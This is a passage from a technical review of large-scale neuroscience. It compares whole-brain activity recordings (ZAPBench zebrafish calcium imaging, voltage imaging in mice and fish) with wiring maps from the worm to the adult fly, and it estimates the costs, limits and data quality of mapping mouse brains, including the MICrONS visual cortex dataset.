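That statement depends on how many neurons a larval zebrafish has. The largest count in a recent calcium recording is 71,721. This is 72% of the round figure of 100,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues use, 92% of the 78,000 that Wang and colleagues cite for a seven-day-old fish, and 62% of the 116,000 that Petkova and colleagues counted, which includes the spinal cord and nearby ganglia. So one could argue that calcium imaging has already passed 90% in a fish. In March 2026 Böhm and colleagues called recordings that show single spikes across an entire brain "within reach", but the largest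 single-spike recording published since then covers only about a quarter of the fish's neurons.

### Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity

The count of 71,721 comes from *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), which turned one fish's recording into a public test of how well brain activity can be predicted. The researchers held a six-day-old larva's head still, left its tail free, and projected moving patterns around it. Electrodes on the tail measured how hard the fish was trying to swim, and the patterns moved in response, as if the fish were making headway against a current. Over about two hours, the fish went through nine conditions, including flashes, drifting dots and darkness. A light-sheet microscope imaged 72 planes of the brain every 914 milliseconds.

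Extracting the neurons took a lot of work. The brain changed shape during the session, so cells no longer lined up with their starting positions by the end. The researchers had to estimate and undo this distortion for every time step. Existing programs did not find the cells accurately enough, so people marked about 2,000 neurons by hand to train a new one.

The task is to predict the next 32 time steps, or about half a minute, from either the previous 4 steps or the previous 256. The score is the mean absolute error. For a prediction *h* steps ahead, this is

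MAE(*h*) = average of |*Â*ₙ(*t* + *h*) − *A*ₙ(*t* + *h*)|

where *A*ₙ is the recorded activity of neuron *n*, *Â*ₙ is the prediction, and the average runs over all neurons and all starting times *t* in the test data. Models train on 70% of each condition and take the test on the last 20%. One condition appears only in the test, to show whether a model copes with a situation it has never met.

The first models mostly beat simple rules such as repeating each neuron's recent average, but left plenty of room for improvement. A network that predicted the three-dimensional film directly did best overall. Models that worked from the extracted traces seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity, even when their design allowed it. Lueckmann and colleagues accept any kind of model and started with ones designed for accuracy over interpretability, so a high score would not by itself explain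 how the fish's brain works.

ZAPBench is unusual because researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain. Researchers had earlier recorded activity in a small piece of one mouse's cortex and then mapped its wiring, but no one had done both for a vertebrate's whole brain. Once the fish's map is finished, modellers will be able to test whether knowing the connections improves predictions of its brain activity.

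### Imaging voltage

Voltage imaging avoids the delay of calcium imaging. It uses a protein that sits in the neuron's membrane and changes brightness with the voltage across it. This shows single spikes and also the smaller voltage changes that don't trigger a spike. Researchers could otherwise measure those smaller changes only with an electrode in or on the cell. Such electrode recordings in living animals have captured at most four neurons at once, according to Zhong and colleagues.

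The main difficulty is collecting enough light. The signal from a spike lasts about a millisecond, so the microscope has to take hundreds or thousands of images per second, and each image gathers few photons. Photons arrive at random, so a count of *N* photons has an unavoidable relative error of about 1/√*N*. The error is 1% with 10,000 photons but 10% with 100, which is enough to hide a spike that changes the brightness by 10%, as spikes do with the protein that Wang and colleagues used. A stronger laser yields more photons but also heats the tissue and bleaches the protein until it stops glowing.

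Until recently, two-photon voltage imaging in mice typically captured about 10 neurons, according to Makin's *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (2026). In December 2025, Zhong and colleagues reported recording 182 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex at 800 images per second, and 225 neurons at just under 400. Two nearly parallel mirrors in their microscope turn each laser pulse into a row of 100 points, which light up one nanosecond apart, so the fastest scan needs no moving parts.

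Vaziri's laboratory followed in July 2026 with FlatMux, described in *Nature Methods*. It splits each laser pulse into 28 beads, spaced so that no pulse lights tissue that another has just lit. In one recording, the researchers followed 180 neurons across 590 by 400 micrometres. Other settings reached 500 micrometres below the surface or 2,000 images per second. The researchers also stimulated a mouse's whiskers while imaging layer 4 of the cortex and layers 2 and 3 above it at the same time, and saw neurons in layer 4 become active first.

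In its press release *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring*, Rockefeller University says FlatMux sets new benchmarks. That is reasonable for its combination of depth and speed, but it records no more neurons than Zhong and colleagues did. Adam Cohen of Harvard, who was not involved, told Makin that the main advance over a similar method from December was that users can more easily change where the pulses land. Cohen also warned that cost and complexity could keep the system from spreading.

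Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, recorded voltage from between 12,935 and 19,039 neurons in each of four zebrafish, 200.8 times a second. The top figure is nearly 100 times the count in mice, mostly because the fish are transparent and a camera can photograph a whole plane of neurons at once. The microscope still had to image 30 planes in under 5 milliseconds. The lens was too heavy to move that fast, so the researchers kept it still and refocused with a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram. Two cameras, each filming half of the view, together took about 6,000 images per second.

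These recordings have serious gaps. Blood cells drifting through the light cast moving shadows that could look like spikes, so the researchers discarded every affected neuron. (Böhm and colleagues report more than 25,000 neurons for this work, which matches the count before any were discarded.) The researchers paralysed the fish because even small tail movements ruined the signal. When they filmed one plane at 1,000 images per second and then kept only every fifth image, 30% of the spikes disappeared, so the main recordings probably missed a similar share. A slower protein would lose almost none, but it would need to be as bright as the present one.

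Even with these losses, the recordings showed the order in which neurons fired, which calcium imaging would have blurred. When an ultraviolet light came on, neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area, fired in a sequence lasting about 200 milliseconds. Those at the outer side generally fired first, and the order repeated from trial to trial.

### Comparing recordings by data rate

Counting neurons favours slow methods, and quoting speeds favours small samples. Zanichelli and colleagues, adapting a chart by Urai and colleagues, combine the two into a data rate:

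*R* = *N* × min(*f*, 200)

Here *N* is the number of neurons recorded at once, and *f* is the number of times per second that the method effectively samples each one. *f* is capped at 200 so that electrodes, which sample thousands of times a second, don't dominate the comparison. A million neurons at about 2 samples per second give 2 million samples per second. Five thousand neurons recorded with electrodes, counted at the cap of 200, give 1 million. The two methods therefore differ by a factor of about 2 on this measure, although their neuron counts differ by a factor of 200.

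| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second, capped | Data rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | about 150 | 1.7 | about 260 |
| Mouse, voltage (Zhong and colleagues) | 225 | 200 | 45,000 |
| Zebrafish, calcium (ZAPBench) | 71,721 | 1.1 | 78,000 |
| Mouse, electrodes | 5,000 | 200 | 1 million |
| Mouse, calcium (Demas and colleagues) | 1,065,289 | 2.2 | 2.3 million |
| Zebrafish, voltage (Wang and colleagues) | 19,039 | 200 | 3.8 million |

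A complete recording of a mouse's 70 million neurons would need 14 billion samples per second, about 6,000 times the rate of the million-neuron recording. A zebrafish larva, with 78,000 neurons, would need about 16 million samples per second, and Wang and colleagues have reached a quarter of that.

The measure is useful for rough comparisons, but it ignores signal quality. It counts a blurred calcium sample the same as an electrode's record of a spike, and it makes no adjustment for the spikes that Wang and colleagues' fast recordings lost, almost a third of the total. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, it also ignores how long a recording lasts. Most of Wang and colleagues' trials ran for 35 seconds, and each of these yielded at most about 130 million samples. The ZAPBench recording had a data rate nearly 50 times lower but produced 565 million samples in two hours.

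### Physical limits on recording a living brain

Marblestone and colleagues worked out in 2013 what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain 1,000 times a second. They assumed the equipment must not warm the brain by more than 2 °C or displace more than 1% of its volume. They described their results as first approximations, open to debate. Some of the obstacles they identified have since become smaller.

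The speed of scanning has improved most. The fastest method on their list took 0.1 microseconds to move a beam from one point to the next, so visiting 100 million neurons once would take 10 seconds. Light beads microscopy takes about 7 nanoseconds per point, which is about 14 times faster. Visiting each of a mouse's 70 million neurons once would still take half a second, 100 times too slow for 200 samples per second. The mirrors no longer limit the speed. The review *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* concludes that the method is limited only by how much light the tissue can tolerate and by the nature of fluorescence. Each flash of fluorescence takes several nanoseconds to fade, so going much faster would require many beams and detectors working in parallel.

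Heat is a harder problem. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that blood flow can carry away about 40 milliwatts from a mouse's brain before it warms by 2 °C. Sending each of 100 million neurons one two-photon pulse of 0.1 nanojoules, 1,000 times a second, would deliver

10⁸ × 1,000 per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts

or 250 times the limit. The limit itself now looks too strict. Demas and colleagues used up to 450 milliwatts and found no heat damage when they examined the tissue, which they attribute to the large window in the skull and the wide area over which the light was spread. Marblestone and colleagues had expected their figure to be an underestimate, partly because it left out cooling through the brain's surface. But 10 watts is still more than 20 times what Demas and colleagues used. Proteins that make their own light would need no laser and would produce far less heat, in theory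 about a tenth of a milliwatt for the whole brain.

Scattering still limits recording depth almost as much as before. The million-neuron recording reached a depth of about 600 micrometres and FlatMux reached 500, while a mouse's brain is several millimetres deep. Three-photon microscopes can image deeper, but they need more intense light, which worsens the heating. Optical fibres could carry light to deep neurons, but they would push tissue aside.

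The limit on volume constrains electrodes more directly. If software can separate the signals of 10 neurons at each electrode, which Marblestone and colleagues considered optimistic, a whole mouse brain needs 7.5 million electrodes. For the wires to fill no more than 1% of the brain's volume, each could have a radius of only about 200 nanometres. Chip factories can make features that small, but nobody knows how to place millions of separate wires that thin in a living brain. Today's Neuropixels probes are far too bulky to meet the 1% limit.

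Recording time is limited too. A brain takes two or three minutes to warm up fully, so short experiments can use more power than long ones. Bleaching also cuts voltage recordings short. In Wang and colleagues' fish, the protein lost half its brightness after about 210 seconds of imaging, although the protein in Zhong and colleagues' mice lost only about 15% over a similar time. Zanichelli and colleagues find that recordings in every species they examined are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan. They expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They are more hopeful about mapping the wiring, because preserved tissue doesn't overheat or move, and researchers can take as long as they need to image it.

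## Mapping the wiring: from the worm to the whole fly nervous system

Neuroscientists have got much further mapping the wiring of dead brains than recording living ones. They have mapped the whole nervous system of a worm and of a fly, and they are now correcting a map of a larval zebrafish's brain. In mice, the largest piece mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Researchers make all these maps in much the same steps, and each step adds its own errors.

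### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Researchers first fix the brain, which means soaking it in chemicals that hold its proteins and membranes in place. They then stain it with heavy metals, which make membranes visible to an electron microscope, and embed it in resin so they can cut it. If the chemicals penetrate unevenly, some membranes look faint or broken in the images, and no later step can restore them.

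Researchers then cut the tissue into thin slices. For the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord described in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, they cut 7,010 slices, each 45 nanometres thick, and collected them on a long tape. Slices can fold, tear or go missing. A neuron's finest branches are less than 200 nanometres across, so a branch can shift by more than its own width over a few missing slices. That makes it hard to tell which outline on the far side of the gap belongs to the same branch.

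UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes a different method. Researchers cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a very thin layer, and scanned again. This gives the same resolution in all three directions, here 8 nanometres. But shaving destroys each layer, so nobody can retake a bad image, whereas slices on a tape can be imaged again.

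The gap between two neurons at a synapse is only about 10 to 20 nanometres wide, far too small for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. An electron microscope produces a grey image in which membranes appear as dark lines, but noise or blur can hide a thin membrane and make two neighbouring cells look like one. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the female fly brain map that became FlyWire, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

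Software then aligns the images. Slices stretch and warp during handling, so the software matches features in neighbouring images and bends the images until they line up. A misalignment of 200 nanometres is enough to wrongly connect one fine branch to the continuation of another.

Segmentation software assigns every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, in the images to a particular cell. For the male fly, the researchers used a flood-filling network, an artificial neural network that starts from a point inside a cell and works outwards, adding neighbouring voxels that it classifies as part of the same cell. It can mistakenly split one neuron into several fragments or merge two neurons into one.

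Another program finds the synapses. In the male fly it detected 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, or nearly seven receivers for each sender. Researchers score such a program by two fractions:

precision = real synapses detected / all synapses detected

recall = real synapses detected / all real synapses

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports an average precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81 for its synapse-detection program. This means that about 18% of the synapses the program detected aren't real, and that it missed about 19% of the real ones.

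### Merges, splits and proofreading

A mistake about a cell's shape can affect hundreds of connections, while a mistake about one synapse affects only one. The male fly map has 25.6 million connected pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, so an average neuron sends signals to about 154 others and receives them from about as many. If the software merges two average neurons, the combined cell appears to have about 600 connections, and nobody can tell which belong to which neuron.

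The effect is worse for anyone tracing a path through the brain. Signals now seem to pass from each of the first neuron's inputs to each of the second neuron's outputs, and from the second's inputs to the first's outputs. If the two neurons share no partners, this creates

2 × 154 × 154 ≈ 47,000

two-step routes that don't exist.

Splits remove connections instead. If a thick branch breaks off near the cell body, all its synapses end up on a fragment that can't be matched to a known neuron. A split near the tip of a twig might remove only one or two synapses.

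Proofreaders correct these errors by examining the reconstructed shapes, checking suspicious places against the original images, and joining or cutting pieces. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, an earlier paper on part of the same male fly, says that limited time and flaws in the data make it impossible in practice to capture every connection. The team aimed to capture as many as was practical without favouring some brain regions or cell types over others. For the full map, proofreaders checked every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections. The 44 person-years they spent come to about half an hour per neuron, assuming 1,800 working hours a year.

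It is hard to know when to stop proofreading because no perfect map exists to compare against. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, found that simple measures of the whole network level off predictably as corrections accumulate. A team can use this to estimate how much further editing would change its results. The method is better suited to questions about the whole network than to questions about a particular circuit, because a single remaining merge error can spoil that circuit while hardly affecting the overall measures.

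### From 300 neurons to 166,691

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the first map of a whole nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*. They traced its roughly 300 neurons by hand and combined images from several worms. Researchers now have about ten complete worm maps, covering both sexes and five stages of development, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

In 2023 researchers published a complete map of the brain of a six-hour-old fly larva. The larva's brain had ten times as many neurons as the worm's. Dattaro's *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement* reports that the map took nearly 5,000 slices. A map of the adult female brain followed in October 2024, and one of the male nervous system in September 2026, when the final paper appeared in *Cell*.

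| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | about 300 | several thousand |
| Fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | more than 50 million |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 124 million |

The neuron count has grown about 550-fold in 40 years, doubling every 4.4 years on average. Nearly all of that growth came in two jumps after 2020, so the average is a poor guide to future growth, and its similarity to Mineault's constant rate for electrodes means little.

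The synapse counts also depend heavily on technique. The male map has more than twice as many synapses as the female one but only 20% more neurons. Some of the extra synapses are in the nerve cord, and better images and software probably account for many of the others.

UKRI announced that scientists had mapped "every connection" in the male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map includes nearly every neuron. The software found 141,780 neuronal nuclei, and 98.9% of them are in a proofread cell. The map's other neurons are mostly sensory cells whose bodies lie outside the brain and cord. The researchers found a counterpart for 97.5% of the neurons in earlier maps of other flies, which would be very unlikely if the reconstructions were badly wrong.

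The connections are much less complete. A connection is useful only if researchers know the neuron at each end. Proofread neurons account for 94% of the sending sites but only 42% of the receiving sites, many of which sit on thin twigs that the software failed to attach to a cell. Both ends belong to proofread neurons in 40.1% of the detected connections. That is about 125 million, which matches the 124 million that UKRI reports. Because the software also missed about a fifth of the real synapses, the map probably contains about a third of them:

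0.81 × 0.401 ≈ 0.32

The male fly map still captures most strong connections despite the missing synapses, because neurons that affect each other strongly usually share many synapses. If each synapse has a one-in-three chance of appearing in the map, a pair joined by a single synapse will be missed two times out of three, but a pair joined by ten will be missed less than 2% of the time. The real chance of missing a pair with many synapses is somewhat higher, because synapses on the same lost twig disappear together. The map is therefore reliable for finding strong connections, but not for establishing that two neurons are unconnected.

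### How far the zebrafish maps have got

Several groups have imaged a larval zebrafish's whole brain finely enough to see synapses, but as of late 2026 nobody has published a fully proofread map. Having the images doesn't guarantee a complete map. *Subsets of extraocular motoneurons produce kinematically distinct saccades during hunting and exploration* used an earlier set of images to trace neurons that move the eyes, but flaws in the images often prevented tracing a neuron to its end.

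The 2025 fish map by Petkova and colleagues has better images and more information about cell types. Before imaging the brain with an electron microscope, the researchers photographed glowing labels that mark excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which let them identify more than 40,000 cells. Software segmented the images, and the team left much of the proofreading to other laboratories, which can correct the neurons they need through a shared online tool. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) cites another whole-brain reconstruction, in which researchers labelled neurons by the neuromodulators they use, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

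The most ambitious project is a collaboration between Janelia, Harvard and Google. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes it as the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate, though it also says the work isn't finished. The map covers a six-day-old fish with about 140,000 neurons, and proofreading it is taking about 35 person-years. The team planned to release a relatively complete draft by the end of July 2026. Laboratories can apply for access to successive versions if they submit no papers based on them before December 2027, so for now the fish map is less open to outsiders than the map of either adult fly.

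The researchers recorded this fish's brain activity before fixing it. Chen (2026) reports in *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* that the researchers can match activity to wiring for a majority of its neurons. This is probably the ZAPBench fish, judging by its age and the people involved. If so, the recording covers 71,721 neurons, about half of the 140,000 in the wiring map. Most earlier estimates of the brain's size implied a higher share.

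Researchers are already getting results from the unfinished map. *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, a conference abstract from 2026, reports loops of connected neurons among the cells that send movement commands down from the hindbrain. It also reports long-range loops between two forebrain areas, which may be the fish's counterpart to the loops between thalamus and cortex in mammals. The incomplete map can show that these loops exist, because proofreaders have found the connections that form them, but it can't yet show that a connection is absent.

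### What it costs to map a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish work costs roughly $100 per neuron. Both figures cover the whole process, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. At those rates, the total is about $5 million for the worm and $14 million for a fish with 140,000 neurons, more than 460 times as many as the worm has.

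Faster microscopes account for part of the saving, and AI segmentation for much of the rest. The people who mapped the worm had to follow every branch by eye from slice to slice, so their work grew with the total length of the branches. Software now does most of the tracing, and people mainly check the places where it may have made mistakes. Their work depends on the number of errors, so better software reduces the cost.

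According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI methods have cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more. They conclude that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. In July 2026, Martinez and colleagues still called proofreading the dominant cost. The estimates most likely differ because the first describes the best available software and the second describes typical projects, many of which started with older tools.

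### The price of a whole mouse brain

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, so the arithmetic is simple:

70 million × $100 = $7 billion

70 million × $1 = $70 million

The first figure is probably too low for present methods, because mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes than those of fish and flies. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, or one for every 8,300 cubic micrometres. The male fly's nervous system has one for every 490. Each mouse neuron therefore requires about 17 times as much imaging.

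A price of $1 per neuron would pay for almost no human labour. Even if the whole dollar went to a proofreader paid $30 an hour, it would buy two minutes of work, whereas each neuron in the male fly took half an hour. A map at that price would need software that makes very few mistakes or can correct its own.

Storage is another large expense. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, which take up a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) at one byte each. A mouse's brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so the raw images would fill half an exabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need about one exabyte, which leaves room for more than the raw images, and that a human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes.

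At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, one exabyte costs $20 million a month, which would use up a $70 million budget in less than four months. AI-based compression has shrunk such images by a factor of up to 128. At that ratio, an exabyte would take up about 8 petabytes and cost about $160,000 a month to store. A cheap map therefore requires compression, but the compression must not remove the faint membranes between cells.

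Seven microscopes took 13 months to image the male fly's 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. At that speed, imaging a mouse's brain would take about 46,000 microscope-years. Proofreading it at the fly's rate per neuron would take about 18,500 person-years.

### Why fixed tissue scales better than living tissue

A project can divide this work among many machines and people. If 1,000 microscopes each imaged a different part of the brain, the 46,000 years would become 46, and if each microscope were also ten times faster, imaging would take under five. Manufacturers already build electron microscopes that scan with many beams at once. Microscopes can also save time by scanning quickly, then rescanning only the places where software predicts it will make mistakes. Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues described such a system, SmartEM, in January 2026.

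Wiring in fixed tissue doesn't change, so researchers can cut a brain into 66 pieces, image them months apart on different machines, and fit the images back together, losing only a little tissue at the cuts. Recording from a living brain can't be divided this way, because researchers can't tell how neurons were active together if they recorded them in separate sessions.

Imaging a fixed brain also avoids the limits on heat and recording time that apply to a living one. The microscopes that imaged the male fly ran for more than a year. If one breaks down, researchers can image the remaining tissue later.

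Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that mapping a mammal's brain is technically difficult but, unlike recording from all of it, not fundamentally limited. That seems right, since no physical law prevents a mouse connectome and the obstacles are money, storage, and software accuracy. Researchers may well therefore have complete wiring maps of large brains long before they can record more than a small fraction of the same brains' activity.

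### Expansion microscopy, barcodes and X-rays

Some researchers hope to use expansion microscopy instead of electron microscopy. They fill the tissue with a gel, attach its proteins to the gel, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the proteins apart while keeping their arrangement, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that were previously too small. *CAVE*, which describes proofreading software that several teams use, calls electron microscopy the only technique able to reconstruct every synaptic connection in a block of tissue, a claim that expansion microscopy now challenges.

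The best versions can distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart within the image plane. Light microscopes blur anything smaller than roughly 300 nanometres, so the tissue has to swell about 15 times in each direction. This increases its volume more than 3,000 times, so a whole mouse brain would fill about 1.7 litres. If the gel swells unevenly, it distorts the tissue, an error that electron microscopy doesn't have.

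In June 2025, Mojtaba Tavakoli, Julia Lyudchik and colleagues published a method of this kind, LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), in *Nature*. Researchers can use it to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. They can also see labeled proteins, which electron microscopy mostly can't show, and use them to help identify cell types and kinds of synapse. Other groups have imaged entire expanded mouse brains far faster than an electron microscope could, but at a lower resolution. A mouse connectome needs both whole-brain speed and synapse-level detail, which have so far come from separate systems.

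Expansion also makes it possible to use protein barcodes. Researchers alter an animal's neurons so that each one makes a random combination of marker proteins, which spread through all of its branches. If the microscope can detect whether each of *k* proteins is present, it can distinguish 2ᵏ combinations, or about a million with twenty proteins. When software finds two fragments on either side of a gap, it can compare their barcodes and join them if they match.

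In the ideal case, where every combination is equally likely, two fragments from different neurons would share a 20-protein barcode only once in a million comparisons. A million codes are too few to give each of 70 million neurons its own, but a barcode only has to distinguish a fragment from the others it might plausibly join. Barcodes could also expose merges, since the barcode would change partway along a wrongly merged cell. Researchers have matched fragments by barcode only in a proof of concept, and faint or uneven labels will make some barcodes hard to read.

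A third approach uses X-rays, which pass through much thicker pieces of tissue than electrons do, so researchers make fewer cuts and lose fewer branches where the tissue is cut. They have used synchrotrons, large machines that produce intense X-rays, to image whole brains in enough detail to see individual cells. Separate experiments have reached a resolution finer than 40 nanometres, enough to see single synapses, but only under specialised conditions. As with expansion microscopy, nobody has yet combined the scale with the detail.

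### Ten cubic millimetres, and who is paying

The next goal in mice is a volume of 10 cubic millimetres, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 2% to 3% of the brain. If the tissue is as densely packed as visual cortex, it will contain about 1.2 million neurons, seven times as many as the male fly. Mapping it at $100 per neuron would cost about $120 million, and the raw images, at a resolution of 10 nanometres, would take up about 10 petabytes.

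The newest large award in the United States instead funds a National Connectomics and Ultrastructure Volume Observatory, which Bock will lead at the University of Vermont. The National Science Foundation granted $19 million over five years in September 2026. Flavin (2026) reports in *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory* that about $16 million goes to Bock and $3 million to the University of California San Diego. Flavin lists mouse brains, shark eyes, parasites and eventually the human brain among the observatory's subjects.

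The University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* states that the goal is to give many more scientists access to imaging that only a few laboratories can do now. Bock told The Transmitter much the same, and plans smaller projects that compare samples instead of looking for another "Mount Everest" to map. The budget fits that plan, since at $100 per neuron, $19 million would pay for 190,000 neurons, or less than 0.3% of a mouse's brain.

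## The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex

A wiring map is more useful if researchers also know how the mapped neurons behaved while the animal was alive. For the worm and the adult flies, the recordings and the maps come from different animals. That often works in flies, because a type of neuron usually has only a few members, and they do much the same job in every fly. In a mammal's cortex, one type can include a huge number of neurons that respond to different things. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues therefore recorded neurons in one mouse and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, *Nature*, April 2025). Their project, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), was part of a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

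### Recording and slicing

The researchers operated on 31 mice, shortlisted eight, and chose one male for the full procedure. His excitatory neurons made GCaMP6s, the slow calcium-sensitive protein. He stood on a treadmill with his head held still under a two-photon microscope while a screen showed videos to his left eye. Each session lasted about 84 minutes, with 64 minutes of clips from films such as *The Matrix*, sports videos and computer-generated scenes, and moving patterns for the rest. Six of the clips appeared ten times per session so the researchers could measure how reliably each neuron responded.

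The published data cover 14 sessions within six days. In most of them the microscope imaged four depths, 6.3 times a second. The sessions yielded 115,372 cell traces from an estimated 75,909 neurons. There are more traces than neurons because many neurons appeared in more than one session. An average session captured about 8,200 traces at once, so most pairs of neurons were never recorded together.

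The mouse was then flown to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where researchers removed the recorded part of the cortex and cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine around the clock so they could stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to produce 2 petabytes of images, which a team at Princeton aligned and segmented.

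The finished block measures 1.4 × 0.87 × 0.84 millimetres. Software found about 524 million synapses in it, with a precision of 96% and a recall of 89%, better than the 82% and 81% for the male fly. An interruption during slicing split the block into two parts, with about 65% and 35% of the slices. All the proofreading described in the paper took place in the larger part.

### What the different neuron totals count

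The split explains why some sources give about 84,000 neurons and others about 120,000. The lower figure is the number of neurons that the researchers had separated into individual cells, all in the larger part. The higher figure is an estimate from MICrONS Explorer, the project's website. It evidently covers the whole block, since 84,000 neurons in 65% of the slices would imply about 129,000 in all of them.

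| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| more than 200,000 | cells of all kinds in the block, including non-neuronal cells |
| about 120,000 | neurons in the whole block (estimate) |
| 84,035 | individually separated neurons in the larger part |
| 75,909 | excitatory neurons recorded over 14 sessions (estimate) |
| 43,679 | excitatory neurons in both the recorded volume and the larger part |
| 15,439 | neurons that people matched between the recordings and the electron microscope images |
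| 1,433 | neurons with proofread axons |

### Matching each recorded neuron to its wiring

Researchers had to find each recorded neuron again in the electron microscope images, after preparing and cutting the tissue had distorted it. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the three steps they used. First, experts marked 2,934 landmarks visible under both kinds of microscope. About two-thirds were cell bodies, and the rest were points on blood vessels. Software used these landmarks to map positions in the living brain to positions in the block. The mapping placed landmarks an average of 3.8 micrometres from their correct positions, less than the width of a cell body.

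Experts then used this alignment to match 15,439 individual neurons by hand. To check the matches, the researchers took neurons that experts had matched independently in several sessions. The responses attributed to the same neuron in different sessions were more alike than those of adjacent neurons, as expected if the matches are correct.

In the third step, software tried to match all the recorded cells, including those the experts had already matched, while minimizing the total distance between partners. The researchers ran this once with the landmarks and once with an alignment based only on blood vessels. Both runs gave the same match for 29,620 neurons, and these matches agreed with the experts' 89% of the time. Roughly one in nine is therefore probably wrong, which is tolerable when averaging over many neurons but risky when studying a single circuit. Later papers often use only 12,000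 to 14,000 matched neurons because they start from the manual matches and add their own quality requirements.

### How much of the wiring is reliable

Dendrites are thick enough for software to trace well, and 99% of the input synapses it assigned to a cell were correct. Axons are thinner, and MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality* warns that they are unsuitable for analysis without proofreading.

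By September 2024, people and error-correcting programs had made more than a million edits, but fewer than 2% of the separated neurons had proofread axons, and many of those axons were incomplete. The proofread neurons' outputs included just over 900,000 synapses with a known neuron at each end, or about 0.2% of all the synapses in the block, compared with 40% in the male fly. Researchers chose which neurons to proofread to suit particular studies, so the sample isn't random.

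Proofreading the axons of all 84,035 neurons would take very roughly 300 to 4,500 person-years. An axon typically needs 100 to 1,000 edits, and one full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week when extending axons, so each axon would take between a day and two and a half weeks. The male fly is a poor guide to how long a mouse connectome would take. Extrapolating from it gives 18,500 person-years to proofread a whole mouse brain, but even the fastest of the rates above gives about 250,000.

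Even perfect proofreading couldn't recover what lies outside the block. The longest excitatory axon the team traced runs for 18.9 millimetres within a block 1.4 millimetres long, and many others leave through the sides. Axons also enter from elsewhere, including those from the thalamus that bring in signals from the eyes. The dataset doesn't include the cell bodies of these incoming axons or any recording of their activity.

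### Neurons with similar responses connect more often

Earlier experiments had found that neurons in V1 are more likely to connect if they respond to similar things, a pattern called like-to-like wiring. Most of those experiments covered small volumes within a single layer. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the MICrONS data to test the pattern across layers and between V1 and neighbouring visual areas. The study started with 148 recorded neurons whose axons people had proofread, and found 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them.

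For each pair, they calculated the signal correlation, which is 1 if the two neurons' responses to a set of videos rise and fall together and 0 if the responses are unrelated. They mostly used responses predicted by a computer model, because the model could be run on 250 new clips. The main results held when they repeated the analysis with recorded responses.

A simple comparison of connected and unconnected neurons would be misleading. Neurons with similar preferences might lie close together, in which case they would connect more often just because their branches meet. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each sender's partners with two groups of unconnected neurons:

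- Near misses, whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the sender's axon without forming a synapse.
- Neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

On average, connected neurons had the most similar responses, followed by the near misses and then the others. Axons thus tend to run towards neurons with responses similar to their own cell's, and they form synapses more often with the more similar neurons among those within reach. The pattern held within V1, within the higher areas, and in both directions between them.

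The model also let the researchers separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Similarity between two neurons in either respect predicted how far the axon of one ran alongside a dendrite of the other. Once the axon and dendrite were close, only similarity in what the neurons responded to generally predicted whether they formed synapses.

These effects are statistically significant but small. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between signal correlation and synapse size across 6,608 connected pairs. The significance level in their figure would imply a correlation nearer 0.12 for that many pairs, but even then signal correlation would explain little more than 1% of the variation in synapse size. They give no single number for the main result, but they compare it to a "small shift" in the correlations of an artificial network. The rule describes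 averages over thousands of pairs and would help little in guessing whether two particular neurons connect.

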